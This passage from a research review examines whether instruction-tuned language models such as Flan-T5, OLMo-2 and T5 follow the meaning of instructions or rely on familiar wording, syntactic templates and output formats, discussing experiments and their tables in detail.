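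Some of the other incorrect instructions were close to correct. One for conceptual combinations asked the model to use the given facts to answer a multiple-choice question, and following it would have meant doing the task properly. The model also scored 63.7% on this dataset when given the nonsensical sentences, five points higher than with the task designer's own prompt, probably because the input already contained a question.

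Sun and colleagues partly accept this explanation. In the conference submission, they conclude that the model responds to the broad type of task, such as classification or question answering, and misses finer distinctions in meaning. To separate the effect of familiar wording from that of the right format, they would also have needed to test newly worded instructions for the wrong task, with the answer options included. If the model had scored around 57% with those, the format would explain the result and familiarity would add little. The existing scores show only that switching to the wrong task lowered scores by 3.1 points on average when the wording was familiar, and that switching to the students' wording lowered them by 3.7 when the task was right.

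### Distance between instructions inside the model

Sun and colleagues also looked for a reason why new instructions hurt some tasks more than others. For each prompt, they recorded the vector of activations in Flan-T5-XXL's second-to-last layer as it produced the first token of its answer. They then measured how far the vector for a new instruction was from the nearest vector for a familiar one:

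*distance(new) = the smallest value of ‖h(new) − h(familiar)‖ over all familiar instructions*

Here *h* is the vector, and the double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. New instructions lowered scores more where the average distance was greater. On MMLU, the average distance was 19.8 and the loss was half a point. On BIG-bench, the distance was 25.3 for two-way classification (a loss of 2.0 points), 26.1 for multi-class classification (2.8) and 37.9 for question answering (3.4).

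The researchers explain the MMLU result by saying that the students wrote general instructions for multiple-choice questions, many of which were already in the training data. If so, a new instruction would do little harm when it closely resembles a familiar one, even if other instructions with the same meaning work badly. Surface similarity would then be an important part of what looks like instruction following.

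The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since it rests on only four averages and a plot of individual results showed only a weak relationship (p = 0.08). The vectors also come from a late stage of processing, so they partly reflect the answer the model is about to give. If a new instruction changes the answer for any reason, the distance will probably grow too. Comparing the wording of the instructions directly would have been a better test of surface similarity. MMLU might also be less sensitive simply because a question followed by four options needs little explanation.

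To reduce the effect of rephrasing, Sun and colleagues placed ten trainable vectors before the prompt and left the model unchanged. They trained the vectors so that the model would answer correctly and give similar output probabilities for an instruction and GPT-4's paraphrases of it. On BIG-bench with new instructions, Alpaca-7B improved from 42.9% to 46.6%, and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 from 51.9% to 53.7%. Fine-tuning the entire model on the paraphrases made both models worse. Choi mentions later methods with similar aims, such as Contrastive Instruction Tuning. Sun and colleagues did not check whether their training also made Flan-T5 respond better to changes in meaning.

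### Words from the training templates

If familiar wording affects a model, a single word might change its answers. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues tested this in *Superfluous Instruction* (2025) by adding "without generating unrelated text", which should make no difference, to the instruction "Answer the following question". They then replaced "unrelated" with nine near-synonyms, such as "irrelevant", and "text" with nouns from the FLAN templates.

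The nouns were chosen using a score that is high for words concentrated in the templates of a few tasks, and words that rarely appear were ignored. The eight chosen were words, hypotheses, articles, answers, summaries, sentences, contexts and questions. Seven low-scoring nouns, including "messages" and "opinions", served as a control. The models were two sizes of Flan-T5 and the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2, which was also trained on FLAN templates. They were tested on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult BIG-bench tasks.

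| Added phrase | Flan-T5 3B: MMLU / BBH | Flan-T5 11B: MMLU / BBH | Flan-UL2: MMLU / BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 / 33.7 | 52.5 / 41.0 | 53.1 / 34.5 |
| With "text" | 46.8 / 30.3 | 49.1 / 33.1 | 48.8 / 20.9 |
| With the eight high-scoring nouns | 46.3 / 27.3 | 46.9 / 30.7 | 37.1 / 16.7 |
| With the seven low-scoring nouns | 46.9 / 28.6 | 47.7 / 34.1 | 48.8 / 25.0 |

The phrase lowered scores whatever noun it contained, so only the difference between the last two rows reflects the effect of task-specific words. That difference is 11.7 points on MMLU and 8.3 on BBH for Flan-UL2, and about one point or less for the smaller Flan-T5. Larger models lost more, but Flan-UL2 has a different base model, so size may not be the reason.

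Individual nouns had uneven effects on Flan-UL2. "Questions" lowered its MMLU score by 35.1 points, but "answers", another high-scoring noun, lowered it by only 1.2. Two of the control nouns, "terms" and "definitions", also substantially hurt performance. Suzuki and colleagues note that "definitions" is rare in the original templates they counted but common in a later version of FLAN. The score they give each noun is therefore only a rough guide to which words will hurt performance.

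A word can act as a surface cue, much as a grammatical pattern might. The sports-understanding task asks whether a statement is plausible and requires a yes or no. "Plausible" also appears in the FLAN templates for a multiple-choice task, and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 often answered with an option such as "(II)". When the prompt included the superfluous phrase, the model gave more yes-or-no answers and its score rose to about 40%, probably because the phrase weakened the link between "plausible" and multiple choice.

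The scoring method probably makes the losses look larger than they are. Suzuki and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly after minor text cleaning. With "questions" in the phrase, Flan-UL2 scored about 18% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably often writing something other than a valid option. Hua and colleagues attribute much of the sensitivity reported in newer models to rigid answer matching like this and to the probability scoring that Sun and colleagues used. A model that doesn't give a valid option has failed to follow the instruction, but it may still be able to answer the question.

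### Newer models

More recent studies have looked at rephrasing, but not at familiar instructions for the wrong task. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews work in which larger models were comparatively robust to rewording, but even strong ones did much worse with the least favourable wording. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following, and found that a reasoning model did notably worse on the paraphrases. Merging that model with an instruction-tuned one removed this drop in performance.

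The test with familiar instructions for the wrong task is harder to repeat because the experimenter needs to know which instructions were in the training data. Sun and colleagues left out Llama 2-Chat for that reason, and the same problem affects any model whose training data is private.

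## Nonsense questions that keep a familiar grammatical pattern

Sun and colleagues could not tell how much Flan-T5 relied on familiar wording, because their wrong instructions also kept the right output format. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) isolated a narrower cue by writing the training data themselves. They asked whether a model learns to link a grammatical pattern with a topic, and whether it then responds to the pattern when the words make no sense.

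### Grammar as a clue to the subject

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same sequence but makes no sense. In the paper's opening example, a trained model answers "France" to both.

If questions about countries usually have this grammar and other questions rarely do, a model can use the grammar to guess what kind of answer to give. Shaib and colleagues call the link spurious when a template is much more common in one subject area than in the data as a whole:

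*P(template | subject area) is much larger than P(template)*

A model that relies on the link will do well until someone uses the same grammar to ask about something else. It might then answer "France" to a question about what people eat in Paris.

This test can be more informative than replacing the instruction with random characters, which removes its meaning, grammar and vocabulary together. If a model still succeeds with random characters, the rest of the prompt must have been enough, but the test does not show which part mattered. Shaib and colleagues remove the meaning but keep the grammar, then change the grammar as well. If a model answers "France" to nonsense with the grammar of the country examples, but not to nonsense with the grammar of the music examples, the grammar must be affecting the answer.

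### A training set with one pattern per relation

The training set contains 21,606 examples built from pairs of names, such as Paris and France, in a collection of Wikipedia facts. The pairs cover 17 relations, including country, occupation and genre, and each relation has its own template. The model reads a sentence containing the first name and has to complete it with the second. The sentences indicate only that the two things are connected, because a phrase like "is located in" would reveal the relation.

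The table shows the sentence for the country relation in each test condition, with Paris filled in.

| Condition | Text the model must complete | Same grammar as in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | Yes |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | Yes |
| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | Yes |
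| Random words ("disfluent") | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | Yes |
| Paraphrase | … a fundamental association exists between Paris and | No |

Each condition also has a cross-domain version, which puts the same pair into a sentence written for another relation. For example, Paris and France might go into the genre sentence, which has a phrase between dashes and ends in "evidently shares an established relationship with". The expected answer is still "France".

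Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned the base and Instruct versions of OLMo-2, a family of open language models, at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The Instruct versions had already been instruction-tuned. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers with the relation's own template, followed by the percentage with another relation's template.

| Model | Original | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
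|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1B | 91 → 35 | 92 → 35 | 91 → 38 | 14 → 18 | 47 → 42 |
| Base 7B | 92 → 47 | 92 → 44 | 91 → 45 | 28 → 28 | 60 → 55 |
| Base 13B | 94 → 37 | 92 → 42 | 92 → 43 | 7 → 9 | 81 → 55 |
| Instruct 1B | 93 → 42 | 91 → 40 | 90 → 41 | 24 → 25 | 53 → 44 |
| Instruct 7B | 92 → 51 | 91 → 43 | 90 → 49 | 22 → 27 | 75 → 63 |
| Instruct 13B | 94 → 40 | 93 → 42 | 93 → 56 | 13 → 24 | 84 → 50 |

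The paper's headline figure of 0.51 ± 0.06 is a mean drop in accuracy. Shaib and colleagues do not give the calculation, but 0.51 matches the average of the six models' drops in the "Original" column, and 0.06 matches the spread between them. Accuracy fell from about 93% to about 42% when the sentence came from another relation. Neither model size nor earlier instruction tuning made the drop reliably smaller.

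The drop is less alarming than it looks, because the model could not have worked out the expected answer from the sentences' meaning. In one published error, the model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "Spain" when the sentence used the expected template and with "province" when it used the template for "instance of", the relation between a thing and its type. Catalonia is closely associated with both. "Spain" is correct only because of how the training data pairs sentences with relations, so a model that learned this pairing did what its training rewarded. The experiment shows that models can learn to choose an answer by the form of a sentence, but not that they would do so against a clear instruction.

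Shaib and colleagues meant the antonyms to test this, and they take the high scores as a sign that syntax can override meaning. But the country sentence replaces "have" with "lack" and "association" with "detachment", and the two reversals largely cancel out, because lacking a detachment means being attached. In another of the paper's antonym sentences, one thing "rarely connects to" another. That is a real reversal, but it still doesn't instruct the model to name something different.

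### Whether the name alone is enough

The OLMo-2 results do not fit a simpler explanation of the opening example, that "Paris" leads a model to answer "France" whatever the other words are. Shaib and colleagues reasoned that, if this were so, scores would be high in every condition, with any relation's template. Instead, accuracy fell by half when the template changed but the names stayed the same, and it never exceeded 28% with random words, so the name alone was not enough for most pairs.

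The name alone may well have been enough for the pairs that the models got right with random words. In that condition, none of the six models did better with the expected grammar than with another relation's grammar, and five did worse, by 1 to 11 points. The expected grammar therefore cannot explain the correct answers, and the name is the most obvious remaining cue. The paper's introductory example, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", belongs to this condition, so it is one of the cases where the paper's controls give the least support to an explanation based on grammar. Zewe's MIT News article on the study, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. However, they usually did not answer correctly when the question was made of random words.

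The models probably learned a sentence frame, meaning a particular arrangement of common words and punctuation, rather than an abstract grammatical pattern. Replacing the main words of a sentence with synonyms had almost no effect on scores, while switching to another relation's template lowered them by about 50 points. The models must therefore have been using something that stays the same when synonyms are substituted but differs between templates. That could be the sequence of parts of speech, but it could also be the punctuation and the small words that hold the sentence together ("is … to have a …"). The random-word version keeps the sequence of parts of speech but replaces nearly all the small words, and the advantage of the expected template disappears.

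Random words may also have lowered accuracy because the models were completing sentences, and some of the wrong answers are natural continuations of the nonsense. Given a sentence in which Massachusetts "cheerfully evaporates within", one model continued with "days of its passage". A country is unlikely to come next, even if the model has recognised the pattern. A version that kept the small words and replaced only the nouns, verbs and adjectives would help separate these explanations.

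The paraphrases, by contrast, change the grammar but can repeat distinctive words from training, such as "fundamental association". The 13-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 84% with them, so it did not need the original grammar, but it could have recognised the vocabulary.

Other evidence also suggests that models rely more on the sentence frame than on the noun. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) tested whether models learn which feature, such as shape or texture, defines a category of nouns. For the texture category, the models were right 98–100% of the time when the prompt included the usual sentence frame. When it included only the noun, they were right 14–24% of the time, which is below chance.

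### Released models and their instruction data

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect outside their own training set, using tasks from FlanV2, a later version of the FLAN collection. They tested OLMo-2-7B, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The main tasks were classifying the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) and classifying entailment (E-SNLI), each with three possible labels.

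The researchers did not know exactly which templates each model had seen with each input, so they used the model's answers as a guide. If the model answered an input correctly with a template's original wording, they counted that pair as in-domain, and otherwise as cross-domain. They dropped inputs that the model got right with every template, then tested the altered wordings.

| Task and model | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
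|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140: OLMo-2-7B | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 59 → 24 |
| Sentiment140: Llama-4-Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 50 → 67 |
| Sentiment140: GPT-4o-mini | 100 → 44 | 50 → 44 | 25 → 44 | 88 → 67 |
| Sentiment140: GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 75 → 57 |
| E-SNLI: OLMo-2-7B | 61 → 46 | 35 → 29 | 33 → 31 | 48 → 43 |
| E-SNLI: Llama-4-Maverick | 84 → 81 | 53 → 53 | 60 → 56 | 72 → 73 |
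| E-SNLI: GPT-4o-mini | 53 → 22 | 58 → 41 | 63 → 50 | 16 → 6 |
| E-SNLI: GPT-4o | 44 → 21 | 89 → 72 | 89 → 74 | 33 → 21 |

Most of the scores fall, and Shaib and colleagues conclude that even large, fully trained models rely on the link between grammar and subject. But the sorting method makes a fall likely even if they don't. A model that misjudged a tweet with the original wording will probably misjudge it again with synonyms, perhaps because the tweet is ambiguous. The cross-domain group therefore contains more of the difficult inputs. Sorting the templates by their frequency in the training data would have avoided this problem.

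OLMo-2-7B is the only one of the four models known to have trained on these datasets, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. By their criteria, a model that relies on grammar should do well in-domain with antonyms and random words. On Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B scored 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words. Shaib and colleagues expect a model that has linked particular *words* with a subject to score high with synonyms and low with antonyms and random words.

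Their best evidence for a grammatical effect in OLMo-2-7B comes from a smaller test on common-sense reasoning. With random words, the model scored 42% in-domain, higher than its 33% with synonyms, and only 9% cross-domain. It also got every paraphrase wrong. But the in-domain scores are all multiples of one-twelfth, so they may come from as few as 12 prompts. Llama-4-Maverick's Sentiment140 scores similarly look like multiples of one-sixth and one-ninth.

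On E-SNLI, GPT-4o scored 89% in-domain with antonyms and random words but only 44% with synonyms. It is odd that nonsense worked twice as well as a clear request. The scoring method may be responsible, because it searched the output for the correct label, and a long, confused answer that mentioned several labels could have counted as correct.

In some answers, models do ignore the question. When asked how one would *not* label the attitude of a tweet about a film, GPT-4o-mini replied that the tweet would likely be labeled positive. Shaib and colleagues also found that familiar grammatical patterns can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

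### Related findings from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the study by Shaib and colleagues, which did not test reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The closest later work, *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), makes a stronger case for the general idea. It studied Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose fine-tuning data is public. About 250 of the training examples ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response is to reject the premise. The finished model also rejected true premises in questions of the same form, for example by denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

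Here the question has a clear meaning and a correct answer, so the model could have relied on the meaning instead of the sentence frame. Murray and colleagues also retrained models with the false-invention examples removed, or with questions about true inventions added, and both changes made the mistaken denials less common. This shows that the false-invention examples caused the mistaken denials. The tests that Shaib and colleagues ran on released models could not show this kind of cause.

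In another experiment, Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The results of Qwen2-7B, a model from a different developer, hardly changed, so the new style had not simply made the questions harder.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from late 2025, appears to make the same kind of error. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", it said that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Its training data is private, so nobody outside Anthropic can trace the cause.

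Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied grammar within each subject area of the training data. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier supporting experiments in which models could recall facts after fine-tuning only if those facts had appeared in several templates during pretraining. Variety may not help with questions like "Where is Paris undefined?", which have no right answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that stronger models coped well with rewording, but every model did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, computing an answer instead of pointing out the problem.

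It is also harder to be sure that grammatical nonsense is meaningless to the newest models. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, describe a model that translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, replaced the content words in 150 passages with invented ones and asked GPT-5.1 to restore them. On a measure of similarity in meaning, its versions averaged 0.59 against the originals and 0.43 against unrelated passages of the same genre. When the researchers also replaced the prepositions and auxiliary verbs, similarity to the originals fell to 0.50.

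A model with this ability might treat "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" as a damaged question and repair it. This probably doesn't explain the OLMo-2 results, because Lupyan and Yang found that only reasoning models did the task well, and the passages they used were hundreds of words long. But anyone repeating the experiment on a current model should first ask it to guess the original question.

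## Swapping task definitions on tasks the model never trained on

Gu and colleagues tested a model on kinds of tasks it had never trained on, replacing each task's definition with one from a random task. Without demonstrations, the model's scores fell almost to zero on tasks with short, fixed answers. The model wrote its answers freely, and because the tasks were unfamiliar, the definition might be the only place where the permitted answers appeared. When Sun and colleagues gave Flan-T5 an instruction for the wrong task, its average accuracy fell by only about three points. This test was easier because the wrong instruction kept the right output format and the scoring considered only permitted answers.

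### Damaged and swapped definitions

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on the training tasks of *Super-NaturalInstructions*, then tested them on the 154 held-out tasks, 119 of which are in English. They damaged each definition in several ways. They inserted or replaced words by having BERT, an older Google language model, fill random gaps with words that fit, so that "English sentence" became "English language". They also swapped in definitions from other tasks, so a model that should correct a sentence's grammar might get a definition about answering a question with words from a given sentence.

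The researchers tested the smaller model three times in each condition, with the definition alone and with the definition plus two correct demonstrations. The table below gives its average results on English tasks over the six categories scored by exact match and the six scored by ROUGE-L.

| Definition | Exact match: definition only | Exact match: with demonstrations | ROUGE-L: definition only | ROUGE-L: with demonstrations |
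|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 53 | 46 | 55 |
| Common words deleted | 32 | 51 | 42 | 55 |
| 5–10 words deleted | 34 | 52 | 42 | 55 |
| 5–10 words inserted | 35 | 52 | 45 | 56 |
| 5–10 words replaced | 36 | 50 | 45 | 56 |
| All words shuffled | 12 | 49 | 32 | 55 |
| One sentence repeated | 38 | 52 | 47 | 56 |
| Sentences reordered | 38 | 52 | 46 | 56 |
| Another task's definition | 3 | 40 | 13 | 51 |

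Repeating or reordering sentences made little difference, as expected, since neither loses information. Shuffling the words also keeps all of them, but it cut the average exact match from 40 to 12 when there were no demonstrations, so the model evidently relied on more than the definition's vocabulary. Gu and colleagues describe the effect of word-level damage as slight, which is fair for the other edits but not for shuffling.

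The results for each category show how uneven the damage was.

| Category | Original | Words shuffled | Swapped | Original, with demonstrations | Swapped, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact match** | | | | | |
| Answerability of a question | 49.8 | 20.1 | 2.4 | 63.6 | 53.3 |
| Cause and effect | 50.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| Coreference (who or what a word refers to) | 36.1 | 18.1 | 4.2 | 48.1 | 41.1 |
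| Purpose of a dialogue | 43.2 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 57.0 | 33.8 |
| Word analogy | 19.7 | 14.2 | 1.8 | 51.8 | 38.2 |
| Entailment | 40.1 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 46.6 | 28.3 |
| **ROUGE-L** | | | | | |
| Data to text | 31.6 | 20.7 | 9.9 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Grammar correction | 83.1 | 71.1 | 7.2 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| Title generation | 33.8 | 21.9 | 10.1 | 37.4 | 27.5 |
| Keyword tagging | 56.3 | 33.9 | 18.8 | 64.8 | 52.2 |
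| Finding shared content | 24.4 | 22.9 | 15.0 | 32.7 | 31.4 |
| Question rewriting | 48.2 | 24.3 | 16.7 | 68.0 | 66.0 |

### How a score can fall below chance

One answerability task gives a passage about the brain and the question "What is surrounded by cerebrospinal fluid?" The model should answer "True" if the passage contains the answer and "False" if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues balanced the labels in their test tasks, so a program that always wrote "True" would get about half of such questions right. If the definition is swapped for one that asks for the answer itself, a model that follows it writes "the brain". This is a sensible response, but it isn't one of the task's labels, so a model that always responds this way scores zero under exact match.

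This explanation is an inference, because Gu and colleagues do not show any of the model's outputs or count the invalid ones. But the scores make it very likely that most answers were invalid. If the model were using the permitted labels, it would need about as much knowledge to score only 1.2% on entailment as to answer reliably correctly.

It is less certain that the model was following the wrong definition. The model scored only 4.2% on cause and effect with shuffled words, which don't describe any other task. The model that Wang and colleagues trained on definitions and examples scored only 12.4 on ROUGE-L when its prompt had neither, just a short label giving the dataset and type of task. That was about 30 points less than with the definition alone. Losing the task description is therefore enough to ruin the output, even when the prompt describes no other task.

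Grammar correction provides the best evidence that the wrong definition itself influenced the model. The model still scored 71.1 with shuffled words, but only 7.2 with a swapped definition. Copying the faulty sentence would have earned a high ROUGE-L, so the model was no longer doing even that. The three runs varied widely, but given the reported spread, none can have scored above 20.

This result also helps explain why the swap barely changed the 11-billion-parameter model's grammar score when the prompt included demonstrations. The faulty sentence alone did not keep the smaller model on task, so the demonstrations probably kept the score steady.

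A fall to nearly zero can also exaggerate how much the definition taught the model about the task. With the correct definition and no demonstrations, the model scored 50.0% on cause and effect, which is what guessing between two labels would give. Its score may have fallen after the swap largely because it no longer knew to write "cause" or "effect". But Wang and colleagues mention that some tasks of these types require free text, so the model may have done better than chance on the others without this showing in the category averages.

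The scoring method also explains part of the contrast with T0. Because T0 could answer only "yes" or "no", it scored near 50% when confused about the task, whereas a model that writes freely can score close to zero when similarly confused.

### Demonstrations as a substitute

Adding two demonstrations prevented most of the drop. On answerability, the swap lowered the score from 63.6% to 53.3% with demonstrations and from 49.8% to 2.4% without them. Gu and colleagues conclude that correct demonstrations with a random definition mostly work better than a correct definition alone. This holds for seven of the twelve categories, but not for cause and effect, dialogue, entailment, title generation or keyword tagging.

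The substitution probably works best when two examples are enough to show what an answer looks like. They are enough for grammar correction, and the swap did not lower its score. The dialogue category lost 23 points, more than any other. One of its tasks has 47 possible labels, all listed in the definition, and two examples can show at most two of them. In one entailment task, the labels are "1" and "0", and two examples may not make their meaning clear. But title generation has no fixed labels and still lost ten points, so unclear labels can't be the whole explanation.

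Whether examples can replace a definition also depends on the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained one model on definitions alone. Given two examples and no definition, it scored 36.4, about 13 points less than the model trained on both definitions and examples. A model trained only on pairs of examples did worse when given only a definition, scoring 22.4.

The larger T5 depended more on the definition, even with demonstrations. Its average over the exact-match categories fell from 59% to 44% with a swapped definition and to 48% with shuffled words. Shuffling lowered its answerability score from 68.0% to 47.2% and its dialogue score from 63.1% to 39.9%, although Gu and colleagues write that only the swap clearly hurt this model. The smaller model lost only about four points on answerability and seven on dialogue.

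On the non-English tasks, demonstrations did less to prevent a drop in scores. When Gu and colleagues swapped the definition, the smaller model's answerability score fell from 72.0% to 40.0% and its entailment score from 20.0% to 5.3%.

Gu and colleagues also asked three graduate students to rewrite the definitions of 23 tasks in their own words. Most scores changed by only a few points when the prompt included demonstrations, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness. But these models kept much of their score even with a random definition, so the small changes are weak evidence that they understood the new wording.

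Without demonstrations, wording mattered a lot. Gu and colleagues tested the models on a separate collection of short prompts, including a group that asked for the cause in a pair of sentences. The larger model's ROUGE-L was 16.3 with "Which of the two events is the cause?" and 44.8 with "The input is a cause and effect, write the cause". Both prompts are much shorter than the definitions the model trained on, so the unfamiliar style may have made it more sensitive to wording.

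### The parts of a definition that matter

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, studied what a task definition adds when demonstrations are already provided. Three of the researchers annotated all 876 English definitions used for training and testing in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, marking what each passage described, such as the input, the action to perform or the output. For classification tasks, they marked the list of labels separately from the explanation of what each label means.

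They then deleted one kind of content from every definition, retrained the model and tested it on 76 tasks excluded from training, whose definitions lacked the same content. Every prompt included two demonstrations. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, the same number as Gu and colleagues' smaller model.

| Content removed | Tokens left | All tasks | Classification | Generation |
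|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 53.6 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Secondary details of input and output | 56% | 52.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| All descriptions of the input | 67% | 51.6 | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| List of labels | 92% | 46.3 | 60.5 | 36.1 |
| Explanations of labels | 89% | 47.3 | 61.3 | 37.0 |
| All label information | 80% | 43.9 | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| The whole definition | 0% | 44.3 | 55.6 | 36.0 |

Label information takes up a fifth of the tokens, and removing it lowered performance as much as removing the entire definition. Secondary details take up 44%, and removing them lowered T5-XL's score by 1.5 points on average and by about four points on classification. The two smaller models, T5-Large and BART-Large, lost almost nothing without these details, and T5-Large improved slightly.

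These figures also limit what we can conclude about demonstrations from Gu and colleagues' results. On classification tasks, T5-XL scored 55.6 with two demonstrations and no definition, while picking a permitted label at random scored 53.4. Adding the full definition raised the score by 15 points. Demonstrations can get a model to produce valid answers without making it much better than chance at choosing between them.

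The kind of label information that mattered depended on whether the labels had appeared in the model's training data. The table shows the change in score on classification tasks.

| Labels | List removed | Explanations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Same set used in a training task | +0.1 | −13.2 |
| New set | −15.9 | −6.1 |

A model trained on many yes-or-no tasks still needs an explanation of what "yes" means in the current task, but it doesn't need to be told that "yes" and "no" are the options. When the labels are new, the list of labels matters more. Yin and colleagues suggest that explanations of the labels help the model separate the meanings that one label has in different tasks. To use these explanations, the model has to connect each label with its description, which takes more than reading the output format.

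The researchers were puzzled that removing label information also lowered the scores on generation tasks, from 41.2 to 35.5, even though those tasks have no labels and their definitions still described the output. The retraining may be responsible, because if the classification definitions are of little use during training, the model may learn to rely less on definitions in general. The retrained model's score on generation tasks was close to that of the model trained with no definitions, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

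Yin and colleagues replaced the prose definition with a form listing the task's category, type of reasoning, subject area and labels. T5-XL scored 53.2 with this form, almost the same as with full definitions, and did slightly better on classification. The form does not explain the labels, but a category such as "Fact verification" may make their meaning fairly obvious.

### Compressing and restructuring the definition

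Yin and colleagues also shortened definitions at test time, using models that had trained on the full versions. Their method divides a definition into a tree of phrases, with whole clauses near the top and single words at the bottom. Working down the tree, it removes one phrase at a time and runs the model on 100 examples of the task. If the score doesn't fall, it leaves the phrase out. The researchers then tested the shortened definition on 100 other examples of the task.

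T5-XL's average ROUGE-L rose from 50.3 to 53.1 when the task definitions were compressed to 41% of their tokens. The compressed definitions kept 80% of the label explanations but only about a third of the main descriptions of the input. They were often ungrammatical fragments, and some had lost the main verb of the instruction.

The model may still have used some of the deleted content when it was present. The demonstrations could supply some of the missing information, and where two phrases meant the same thing, the method could delete either one. The improvement also depends on having 100 solved examples of each supposedly unseen task to guide the cuts. Still, the compression results match the retraining results on which content matters most, and compression did not change the model's training.

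Finally, Yin and colleagues rewrote every definition as three labeled entries for the input, action and output, and retrained the models on them. On the official test tasks, this raised T5-Large from 47.5 to 50.8 and T5-XL from 54.1 to 55.6. An extra training stage, in which the models learned to produce the entries from two demonstrations, added about half a point to each. Yin and colleagues suspected that the larger model gained less because it was already better at finding the key information in ordinary prose. They tested no models above 3 billion parameters and expected some of their conclusions to change with stronger models.

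## Training on instructions that are simplified, scrambled or removed

Gu and colleagues damaged their definitions after fine-tuning, which tests whether a trained model's output depends on the instruction. Other researchers have damaged the instructions in the training data to test whether a model needs correct instructions to acquire its abilities.

A model's output can depend on the instruction even if fine-tuning did not teach the model that connection. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on recipes, letters and summaries after deleting the requests that prompted them, and the model then writes a tiramisu recipe when someone asks for one. Asking for a letter instead would change the output completely, so the output depends on the instruction. But fine-tuning cannot have taught the model to connect requests with responses, because the training data contained no instructions.

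Researchers who train a model on damaged instructions also have to choose whether to test it with normal or damaged ones. The model may never have seen normal instructions, and damaged ones may leave out information the task requires. Either choice can lower the score for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned.

### FLAN trained without instructions

Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN's gains came simply from training on many tasks. They trained one version of the model on inputs and outputs alone, with "The dog runs." as an input and "Le chien court." as its output. They trained another with the name of the task and dataset before each input, as in "Translation: WMT'14 to French". They evaluated both on four types of task held out of training: entailment, reading comprehension, translation, and factual questions with no reference text.

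Both versions did substantially worse than FLAN, and Wei and colleagues conclude that training with instructions is crucial for unseen tasks. They had to test the first version with FLAN's normal instructions, since nothing else would have indicated the task. Part of its lower performance may therefore come from seeing instructions in testing but not in training. This is less of a concern for the second version, which they also tested with the kind of name it had trained on. But the name of an unseen dataset gives a model less information than an instruction does.

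### Labels without definitions

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) reached a much more sceptical conclusion. They trained their main model, a 770-million-parameter T5, on 756 tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions* and tested it on 119 others. They cut each classification task's definition down to its list of permitted labels and deleted the definitions of all other tasks, most of which involve generating text. Both the training and test prompts used these simplified definitions, along with two correct demonstrations.

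The resulting models did almost as well as models trained and tested with full definitions, whether they had 10 training examples per task or 800. In a second experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but trained models with a demonstration whose answer was wrong but in the right format. These models scored almost the same as models trained with correct demonstrations when they had up to 50 training examples per task, and slightly lower when they had 200.

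Those scores come from test prompts with correct demonstrations. Wrong demonstrations at test time lowered every model's score. Most of the drop came from analogy tasks, where the demonstration shows which relation to complete. The score also fell for the model trained on wrong demonstrations, so that model could still learn from a demonstration at test time.

Kung and Peng also compared their models with a program that picks one of the permitted labels at random.

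| Model | Answers that are valid labels | Exact match on classification |
|---|---|---|
| T5 without instruction tuning | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5 tuned on one example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random guesser | 100% | 42.6% |
| T5 tuned on ten examples per task | 96% | 44.3% |
| The same model, restricted to valid labels | 100% | 47.1% |
| T0 | 65% | 34.0% |
| T0, restricted to valid labels | 100% | 51.3% |

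Training T5 on one example per task raised its score by about 30 points, but only to the level of the guesser. Kung and Peng conclude that most of the improvement may come from learning the output format, especially when there is little training data. T0 scored below the guesser until the researchers restricted it to valid labels, which shows how much the format can matter.

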